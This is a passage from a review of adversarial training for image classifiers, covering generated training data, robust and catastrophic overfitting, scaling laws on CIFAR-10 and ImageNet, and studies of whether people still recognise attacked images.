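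They also measured how much the missing labels mattered on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at a radius of 4/255. With 73,000 training images, accuracy under PGD was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 more images raised it to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with their true labels. This fits Zhai and colleagues' theorem that a learner can get most of what robustness requires from unlabelled data.

In a separate experiment, Carmon and colleagues trained networks for randomised smoothing and certified them at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. Certified accuracy does not depend on an attack, so failed attacks cannot explain the whole benefit of the extra images.

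### Generated images

The added images can be generated from the training set itself. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images, on only the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They used it to generate a million new images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and added them to adversarial training. Ten WRN-28-10 networks trained without the generated images averaged 54.44% robust accuracy. The same architecture reached 60.73% with the million images and 63.38% with 100 million, though the 100-million run also trained for five times as long.

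The choice of generator made a large difference. Robust accuracy stayed below 56% with images from BigGAN and VDVAE but rose to 58.17% with images from StyleGAN2. Even the crudest generator, a single multivariate Gaussian that Gowal and colleagues fitted to each class, added almost a percentage point, although its images were only blurry smears of colour.

The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 images, so those images, together with the assumptions about pictures built into the generator, were enough to reach at least 60.73% robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training had not used all the information in them. The robust error due to limited data therefore depends on how a training method uses a dataset as well as on the number of images.

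Gains on other datasets were smaller. Generated images raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN and from 30.03% to 33.49% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, they raised it only from 44.44% to 45.30%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, isolated the effect of the number of generated images more cleanly. They trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so the amount of training stayed the same whether the generated images came from a pool of 50,000 or 50 million. The "best" column below gives the robust accuracy at the epoch that did best on held-out validation images.

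| Generated images in the pool | Best | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first 500,000 images produced more than eight of the ten points gained. The rows differ mainly in size, but also in selection, because Wang and colleagues kept only the best-scoring fifth of the images for the million-image pool and used all of them for larger pools.

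They also varied picture quality. Running the generator for 5 steps instead of 20 worsened its FID from 1.8 to 35.5. FID measures how far the generated pictures are, as a group, from the real ones. Training with a million of these poor pictures gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%, more than five points below the result with good ones but still above the result with no generated pictures.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations of an image. This consistently improved adversarial training across datasets and settings, more than generated images alone did.

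### Robust overfitting and training length

Without generated images, the network in the table peaked at epoch 91 and then lost nine points, even though its training loss kept falling towards zero. Rice and colleagues first described this pattern in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked test images declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, usually starting shortly after the training schedule cuts the size of the weight updates. The standard remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that performed best on validation images.

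Robust overfitting offers another explanation for TRADES's nine-point lead over Mądry's network, much of which probably came from when training stopped. Rice and colleagues got similar improvements from plain PGD training with early stopping, according to *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021).

Whether longer training helps depends on the data. When Wang and colleagues doubled training from 400 to 800 epochs without generated images, the best robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%, and the best epoch came at or near the end of every run.

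Another remedy is weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the weights from training. Rebuffi and colleagues compare it to an ensemble of networks from different points in one training run, so it resembles the votes that Hanneke and Shaeiri analysed but takes less compute. It does not eliminate robust overfitting, because the older, better weights gradually count for less in the average. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that averaging would help most when robust accuracy held steady throughout training.

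They tested this with CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. Three earlier studies had found that such alterations did not improve robustness. On its own, CutMix left peak robustness about the same but prevented the later decline, and the averaged network kept improving until the end of training. CutMix and averaging together reached 60.07%, compared with 57.14% for the best previous network trained without extra data.

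CutMix helped less once generated images were available. Adding it to training with a million images from the diffusion model raised robust accuracy only from 63.58% to 64.20%. In Wang's experiments, which used better images and a smaller network, it lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%. CutMix and generated images both counteract robust overfitting, so it makes sense that their gains overlap. An effect measured in one training recipe can be several times smaller in another, or have the opposite sign.

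### Loss, network and radius

In a systematic 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues varied many of these settings. They estimated the gains from TRADES and weight averaging at about one point each, far less than the gain from a million good generated images.

Network size matters more. Trained with the same recipe and no generated images, a small network called ResNet-18 reached 50.64% robust accuracy, the larger WRN-28-10 reached 54.44%, and the largest, WRN-70-16, reached 57.14%. With 100 million generated images and longer training, they reached 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, so the smallest network with generated images beat the largest without them. Redesigning a network without making it much larger has had less effect. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a modified WRN-70-16 that raised Wang's best result from 70.69% to 71.07%.

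The activation function is the non-linear operation a network applies to each unit's output. Gowal, Wang and Bartoldson all used a smooth one called SiLU, so it cannot explain the differences between their networks, and comparing those networks does not show how much SiLU contributes to robustness.

Wang and colleagues tested several training settings on WRN-28-10 with generated images. Raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by one point and reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising it to 8 reduced clean accuracy further without improving robustness. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in each label, added half a point. Increasing the number of images per weight update from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points. Five repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so these differences are larger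 than chance variation between runs, though small compared with the effect of data.

For any fixed network, true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, because the larger set of allowed changes contains the smaller one. Accuracy still declines when researchers train a new network for each radius. On SVHN without extra images, Carmon's network reached 75.3% at 4/255 and Gowal's reached 56.8% at 8/255. The networks and attacks differed, so these figures only roughly indicate how steep the decline is. Carmon and colleagues found that unlabelled images also helped at radii other than 8/255.

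### Single-step training and its collapse

Single-step methods replace the ten PGD steps with FGSM or a variant of it. In Bartoldson's units, this reduces the compute for a plain adversarial training step from about 23 to about 5. These methods can work well for many epochs and then fail within a single epoch.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It removes nearly all of a network's robustness at once, while robust overfitting reduces it over many epochs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saw accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fall from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a repeat run with the network saved every 25 batches, the drop took only 75 batches. The network continued to resist FGSM, and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86%,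 so testing with that attack alone would have been badly misleading.

If the loss surface bends sharply enough, FGSM's single step misses the points where the loss is high, as in the two-pixel example. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by bending the surface around its training images instead of becoming robust. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Pan measured the angle between the training attack's direction and PGD's. Its cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Afterwards it was zero, meaning that the two directions were perpendicular, and the network was in effect training on clean images.

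*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a network's hidden, learned response to a particular trigger. Here the trigger would be the pattern that the training attack adds to each image.

Training does not correct the collapse because the collapse barely changes the training loss. Pan tested points on a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along that line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse.

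*SORA* (2026) lists many ways researchers have tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting, including random starting points, added regularisation terms and adaptive step sizes. Pan's remedy resets the network to the running average of its weights whenever accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. A single-step method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset also relies on a 10-step PGD test to detect a collapse, and one of his other runs scored well on that test after it had lost its real robustness.

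### The FastAT benchmark

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using three random seeds and no extra or generated images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds for some of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
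|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT (single-step) | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET (single-step) | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS (single-step) | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 s |
| Plain FGSM (single-step) | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| ELLE (single-step) | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |

When both methods use weight averaging, LIET is half a point less accurate than PGD. This is the fair comparison because Pan and Yao gave the single-step methods weight averaging. LIET is almost six points more accurate than PGD without averaging and trains in 37% of the time, but averaging raised PGD's accuracy by six points and added about a minute to its training. On this network, once a single-step method avoids collapse, the additional attack steps add very little robustness, even though they take up most of PGD's training time.

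The six-point gain from averaging is far larger than the roughly one point that Gowal's group found with a different recipe. Anyone who compared only LIET with plain PGD would have attributed the gain from averaging to the attack.

ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points across three runs is a sign of catastrophic overfitting. Its mean was 32%, and no method in the benchmark averaged much above 50%, so a spread this wide implies that one run ended at about 3% and the other two in the 40s. ELLE still averaged 47.19% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, so the failed run must have kept much of its apparent robustness under PGD. Reporting only one lucky seed, or only PGD accuracy, would have made ELLE look competitive.

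A method that does well on CIFAR-10 can do poorly on harder datasets. NuAT, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where averaged PGD reached 26.90%. LIET stayed close to averaged PGD on CIFAR-100, at 26.64%, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where LIET reached 19.88% and averaged PGD 19.77%. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's designers, but other single-step methods come close to the same results. For instance, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% on CIFAR-10 for a variant of FGSM that adjusts the shape of its step to the gradient. That comparison also holds the architecture and protocol fixed.

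### Whether generated images resemble the test set too closely

Pan and Yao excluded generated images partly because they suspect that huge generated datasets blur the boundary between training and test data and so inflate robustness scores. They cite an earlier paper, *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which found that large generated datasets were more similar to the test images than the original training set was, judged by the features a network extracts. The test images that gained the most robustness had the closest generated matches. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images could give robust accuracy comparable to training on all of them.

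Some of this similarity is due simply to the number of generated images. The closest match to a test image among 50 million images will usually be closer than the closest among 50,000, even if all 50 million are new photographs. A generator that has seen only the training images and still produces a near-match to a test image has learned something true about what such photographs look like. Gowal and colleagues checked for a bias by comparing equal numbers of training, test and generated images. Of the diffusion model's images, 29.29% were closest to a training image, 29.17% were closest to a test image, and the rest were closest to another generated image.

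The 1% experiment is weaker evidence of inflation than it first seems, because an experimenter has to look at the test set to select pictures by their similarity to the test images. The makers of the leading networks did not do this when they generated their pictures. The experiment shows which pictures help most on these particular test images. Carmon's network still gained seven points from added photographs after every one close to the test set was removed, so near-copies cannot be the only reason that more data helps.

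The objection is stronger when people compare training methods. A network trained on 50 million generated pictures may beat one trained on 50,000 photographs even if its training algorithm is no better, which is a good reason for the benchmark's ban. Testing the leading networks on new photographs of the same ten classes would show directly whether any of their robustness is specific to CIFAR-10's test images.

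### Plateaus

When a single change raises robust accuracy and everything else stays the same, the change caused the gain in that setting, and the errors it removed were avoidable. A change that stops helping is much harder to interpret. In Wang's experiment on the number of generated images, robust accuracy levelled off at about 64.5%, and going from 5 million images to 50 million added only half a point. If nothing else had been varied, this plateau could have been mistaken for a sign that accuracy was near the limit for CIFAR-10.

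Wang and colleagues then trained the same architecture for longer, with larger batches, and reached 67.31%. A different architecture, WRN-70-16, reached 70.69%. The plateau at 64.5% was therefore specific to one architecture and training schedule. A plateau at Bartoldson's 73.71% could also come from the architecture and training schedule rather than a limit of the task.

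## How robustness grows with model size, data and compute

A single curve like Wang's cannot show where robustness stops increasing. Some researchers have instead trained many networks, varying both their size and the amount of training data, and looked for a scaling law, a single formula that describes all the results.

Most scaling laws consist of power laws, in which every tenfold increase in a resource divides the loss, or one part of it, by the same factor. Researchers fit the law by choosing the constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses, then check it on runs they left out. They can then use a law that passes to predict results for networks that nobody has trained, though the prediction becomes riskier the further it goes beyond the data.

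### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, using ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss with β = 5. They generated seven sets of CIFAR-10 images, with FIDs from 35.5 (poor) to 1.65 (very good), mostly by varying the number of steps a diffusion model took to make each image. Each run used 5 million to 100 million images from a single set, though runs on three of the sets used at most 30 million. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so longer training meant more data.

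They then attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD, measured the TRADES loss, and fitted

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is the irreducible remainder, the loss that would be left with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Image quality enters through two of the constants:

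B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to runs on their best image set and the two quality constants to runs on three other sets. The fitted values were A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23, E = 0.48, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. With an α of 0.24, halving the size term requires a network 18 times as large. The remainder is 0.48 for perfect images (an FID of 0) and 0.56 for the best set. The law accurately predicted the losses on two further sets.

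A straight line converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

For the largest network and 100 million of the best images, the three terms are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.731, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71% under this PGD attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is typically about one point lower.

### Splitting a compute budget

Training one of these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for ordinary language models. The factor is large because a convolutional network applies each weight at an average of about 145 positions in an image, each use takes a multiplication and an addition, and a TRADES training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes.

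With a fixed compute budget, training a larger network means using fewer images. The split is best when shifting a little compute either way would gain as much as it loses, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Because the exponents α and β are almost the same, the two terms should be about equal, and network size N and the number of images D should both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

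Wang's record network was far from this balance. The table compares it with a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on the same budget. The terms come from their fitted constants at an FID of 1.65, and the image counts include repeats.

| Network | Parameters | Training images | Size term | Data term | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang) | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 70.69% |
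| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 71.59% |

The smaller network was almost a point more robust, about twice the gain the formula predicts. Some of the difference may come from the better images it used.

It can make sense to train a network smaller than the best split gives, because a smaller network takes less compute to run. For example, at one training budget the best split is 93 million parameters and 287 million images, with a size term of 0.082 and a data term of 0.085. Halving the network multiplies the size term by 2^0.24, or 1.18, and raises it to 0.097. Keeping the loss the same then requires a data term of 0.071, which takes 2.3 times as many images. Half the parameters times 2.3 times the images is 1.15 times the training compute, though Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at only about 10%. In return, each later use of the network takes half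 as much compute.

Poor images shift the balance toward larger networks. At an FID of 35.5, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the best number of images as only the 0.27 power, because adding more poor images soon stops helping.

### The record and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to train WRN-94-16, a network with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, six times as many as the largest run in the original grid. The fitted constants predict about 74% under PGD for this network, or 73% under AutoAttack, so the law was accurate to about a percentage point when extrapolated that far.

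Going further gets expensive quickly. The next table applies the published constants to larger budgets, assuming the best split each time.

| Operations | Accuracy under PGD, best available images | Accuracy under PGD, perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| no limit | 84% | 90% |

The plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report is therefore a forecast that assumes perfect generated images, which no generator yet produces. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the best processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Under the formula, that computation would train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images.

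The grid behind this forecast covers about a thousandfold range of compute. The forecast's 10³⁰ operations is 4 billion times the top of that range and 700 million times the compute of the record run. The law's success at six times the top of the range is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the law holds at 4 billion times.

### How firm the plateau is

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two other laws to their runs. The simplest is a power law fitted to the lowest loss at each level of compute, with no term for irreducible loss. The most complex has a different data term, in which poor image quality limits how much any number of images can help. With its fitted constants, no number of images with an FID of 35.5 is more useful than a few hundred thousand perfect ones.

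| Law | Remainder, perfect images | Loss at 10²⁵ operations, images with FID 1.76 | Same, as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law only | none | 0.50 | 88% |
| Law given above | 0.48 | 0.61 | 80% |
| Law with quality limit | 0.52 | 0.63 | 79% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the three approaches give similar results, which is mostly true for choosing a network size but not for predicting a plateau. Although all three laws describe the same experiments, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while under the other two laws no amount of compute can bring the loss below 0.55 on those images. The two laws that predict a plateau have a constant term. The power law has none, so it cannot produce a plateau whatever the data look like. Even between the two laws with a constant term, the difference in remainder moves the limit for perfect images from 90% to 87%.

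Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. A straight line fits the measured runs well (R² = 0.98), but it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must flatten below the lowest losses in the grid, which were around 0.73. If it starts to flatten before loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is lower than 90%. A straight path from the last measured point to 100% accuracy at zero loss would put the plateau at about 81%.

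Any loss that remains also need not come from errors. These networks were trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the right class at 91% instead of 100%. A network that assigned exactly 91% to the right class on every image, attacked or not, would make no errors and still have a loss of 0.09.

The fitted law may also overstate how fast robustness on new photographs grows with D, because part of the benefit of more images may come from the close matches to test images that Pan and colleagues found.

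### A law without a plateau

Debenedetti and colleagues had already fitted a scaling law to 320 CIFAR-10 networks of their own. The two teams share a co-author, but the training runs are separate. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the loss, network size, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, with and without a million generated images. They divided the range of compute, which covered two orders of magnitude, into 19 bins, took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

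accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

Under this formula, accuracy keeps rising with compute, but extremely slowly. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Going from their best result, 60.14%, to 100% would take about 10²² times the compute. They concluded that scaling compute alone may not solve the problem.

The fit is looser than Bartoldson's, with an R² of 0.76, and later results soon exceeded its predictions. Bartoldson's record run used roughly 35 times the compute of the largest networks in this study. The formula predicts 62% accuracy at that compute, but the run reached 73.71%. Bartoldson's team had a better training recipe and hundreds of times as many generated images, of better quality, and the formula accounts for none of these differences. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that robustness grew faster with compute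 when they used generated images.

They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. Using the published settings for Gowal's WRN-70-16, they reached 59.92%, while Gowal's team had reported 63.58%. Under their own scaling law, closing that 3.7-point gap would take several hundred times as much compute. A curve fitted to one team's runs can therefore reflect that team's training recipe as much as the effect of scale.

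### Transformers on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson's networks are all wide residual networks, which use convolutions to combine neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Transformers need a lot of data, and for years they trailed residual networks on CIFAR-10.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with TRADES on the 50 million images that Wang's team had generated. A mid-sized transformer, ViT-B/2, had 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained without generated images, and 73.77% when trained on nine generated images for every real one.

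ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, slightly above Wang's WRN-70-16, which has three times as many parameters. Three times as much training raised ViT-B/2's accuracy to 72.52%. A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. The transformers were trained with a different optimiser from Wang's, but switching a residual network to that optimiser added only 0.1 points, so the optimiser alone does not explain the gain.

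The 74.97% robust accuracy is 1.3 points above Bartoldson's record, even though its training images were slightly worse. Both networks trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats. If AutoAttack is as reliable on transformers as on residual networks, the optimal robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most about 25%. The result shows that a law fitted to residual networks doesn't describe the best robustness a given amount of training can achieve. It doesn't contradict the predicted plateau, because it is still far below 90%.

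### Web-scale training on ImageNet

Most scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 rely on generated images, but ImageNet researchers can add real photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they call AdvXL to train transformers with up to a billion parameters on as many as 1.3 billion images.

Ordinary adversarial training at this scale would have required far too much compute. AdvXL does most of the training on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then trains briefly on full-resolution images with three attack steps. In a test on ImageNet alone, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 pixels across to 112 cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to a numerical summary of its caption,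 which a separate, frozen language network produces.

The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet. Compute is relative to the first row.

| Network | Training images | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 11 | 54.9% |
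| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16, trained longer | plus ImageNet-21K | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14, trained longer | plus ImageNet-21K | 16 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16, trained longer | plus LAION (400 million) | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14, trained longer | plus DataComp (1.3 billion) | 77 | 68.2% |

The gain from a larger network depended on the training data. With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H tripled the compute and added 0.2 points of accuracy. With the larger ImageNet-21K, the same change added 2.2 points. Replacing ImageNet with the more varied ImageNet-21K also raised ViT-L's accuracy by 1.4 points at the same compute.

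From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in compute, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson's law predicts a gain of only two or three points for a tenfold increase starting from 10²¹ operations. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet runs changed both the source and the number of photographs, but it suggests that the slow growth on CIFAR-10 is not a general property of adversarial training.

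The largest AdvXL network, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 59.6%, using about 12 times as much compute. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since reached 71.54% by scaling up the number of generated images and the network size, which required dealing with a loss that oscillated during training and led to overfitting. The half-point gain is about the size of the sampling error on the 5,000 test images that AdvXL used, so the result matters mainly because it shows that generated images can now match web photographs on ImageNet. A year after AdvXL, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extended web-scale adversarial training to vision-language models, training them from scratch where earlier work had lightly retrained existing ones.

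### The study of 36 vision models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the image is changed. On average, this rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times the data and 13.4 points lower with ten times the parameters.

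Large models usually train on large datasets, so the figure for each includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the effect of ten times the data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of model size shrank only to 12.5 points. The models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. DINOv2-G, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on 155 times as much data.

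These figures measure how often a model fails on typical altered images, so they do not measure adversarial robustness, which depends on the worst alteration a threat model allows. The attacks shifted colours and brightness at random, laid geometric patterns over the image, pasted in objects, added noise or blur, or replaced photographs with drawings and other renditions. The changes had no size limit, but they were chosen without using the model under test. More data can reduce failures on typical altered images without improving robust accuracy, as it did for Carmon's network with ordinary training. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should use gradient-based attacks to see whether the trends hold.

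### What a fitted plateau can mean

If Bartoldson's plateau is real, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. An unlimited network would remove the error caused by the limits of the model class, and unlimited perfect images would remove the error caused by limited data. The remaining error, roughly 10 points, would be the optimal robust error plus any error left by imperfect training, minus any errors the attack missed.

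Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the plateau to the task. They argue that some attacked images no longer match their labels, and a small human study led them to a similar figure of about 90%. If they are right, the plateau would be close to the limit set by the benchmark itself. But plausible fits give a wide enough range of plateaus that a match to within a percentage point is partly luck.

Training could also account for some of the remainder. Every run in the grid used the same loss, with β fixed at 5. For transformers, Wu, Song and colleagues got the best robust accuracy at β = 3, though the difference was only 0.3 points. Making the network larger doesn't correct a poorly specified loss or a ten-step attack that misses the worst examples, so error from either would be part of the remainder.

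The architecture may matter as well. A residual network of unlimited size could in principle represent any classifier, but training might never find the robust ones, and a different architecture might make them easier to find. Fitting the same law to transformers on the same images would test this. A clearly smaller remainder would mean that residual networks cause part of the plateau, while a similar one would make it more likely that the task itself sets the limit. Wu, Song and colleagues tried only four combinations of network size and training length in their scaling tests, which is too few to estimate a remainder.

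## Whether people still recognise the attacked images

A benchmark compares a network's answers with the labels of the original photographs, which is fair only if the attack doesn't change the right answer. If an attack alters a photograph of a horse until people take it for a dog, the answer "dog" matches people's judgment, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Researchers usually assume that a limit of 8/255 rules this out. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the attacked images that their record network misclassified.

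### The CIFAR-10 study

AutoAttack had fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each one, and then the clean version, with no time limit. They chose from the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. About 280 of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to these photographs. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

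Removing the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% (7,371/10,000) to 79.49% (7,371/9,273). Of the original 26.3 points of robust error, 19.0 come from valid images and 7.3, just over a quarter, come from invalid ones.

Even that share is uncertain. The raters labelled only about 64% of the attacked images correctly, but they also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so some of the 727 images may have been unreadable or mislabelled before the attack. The network misclassifies 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack, and images that models get wrong are likely to include some with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, have a wrong label.

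The validity rule can also let unreadable images through. If four raters guess independently among three plausible classes, at least two will be right 41% of the time.

Removing an image may also overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack found one change that made the image unreadable, but another change within the same limit might fool the network and leave the image readable. Nobody has searched for such changes on the 727 images.

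### What the 90% figure measures

The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues added the 7,371 images that the network got right, which gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. They present this as an estimate of human performance and note that it is close to the plateau their scaling law predicts.

The calculation assumes that people would label all 7,371 other images correctly, although the raters never saw them. If people mislabelled 2% of these images, the figure would fall to 89.0%.

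A more serious problem is that the attack targeted the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would most mislead these three people. The same calculation gives GPT-4 a score of 85.31%, well above the network's 73.71%, but this does not mean GPT-4 is more robust, because nobody attacked it either. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not show how people would perform if the attack targeted them. The 90.46% measures how well people can recognise images designed to fool one network, and a different network would give a different figure.

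Three colleagues on one research team are also a small and unusual sample. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, calls for large samples of reliable and unbiased human data. No larger study seems to have repeated the count on CIFAR-10.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a little more evidence that attacks within 8/255 can mislead people. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Like the network, most of the audience took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. But a short list can produce agreement by itself. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people often make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and that their agreement with networks fell to near chance once the experimenters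 controlled for such factors. Guessing of this kind can't explain the CIFAR-10 raters' errors, because they chose from all ten classes and did much better on the clean versions.

### Which attacks mislead people

Attacks on ordinary networks can influence people, but they rarely change what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used ten ordinary networks to compute image changes of at most 32/255 per pixel. Their 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

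As a control, the team turned some of the changes upside down before adding them to the photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but stopped the attack from working. People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control. When the photograph showed neither of the two classes, the attack also influenced which wrong answer people chose. But people generally still recognised the original object when they had unlimited time.

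Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. About 390 people in each experiment compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. In one experiment, with changes limited to 2/255, people chose correctly 52% of the time, counting as correct the version that the attack had pushed towards the named class. Guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people classified a single image instead, they made few errors even at 16/255.

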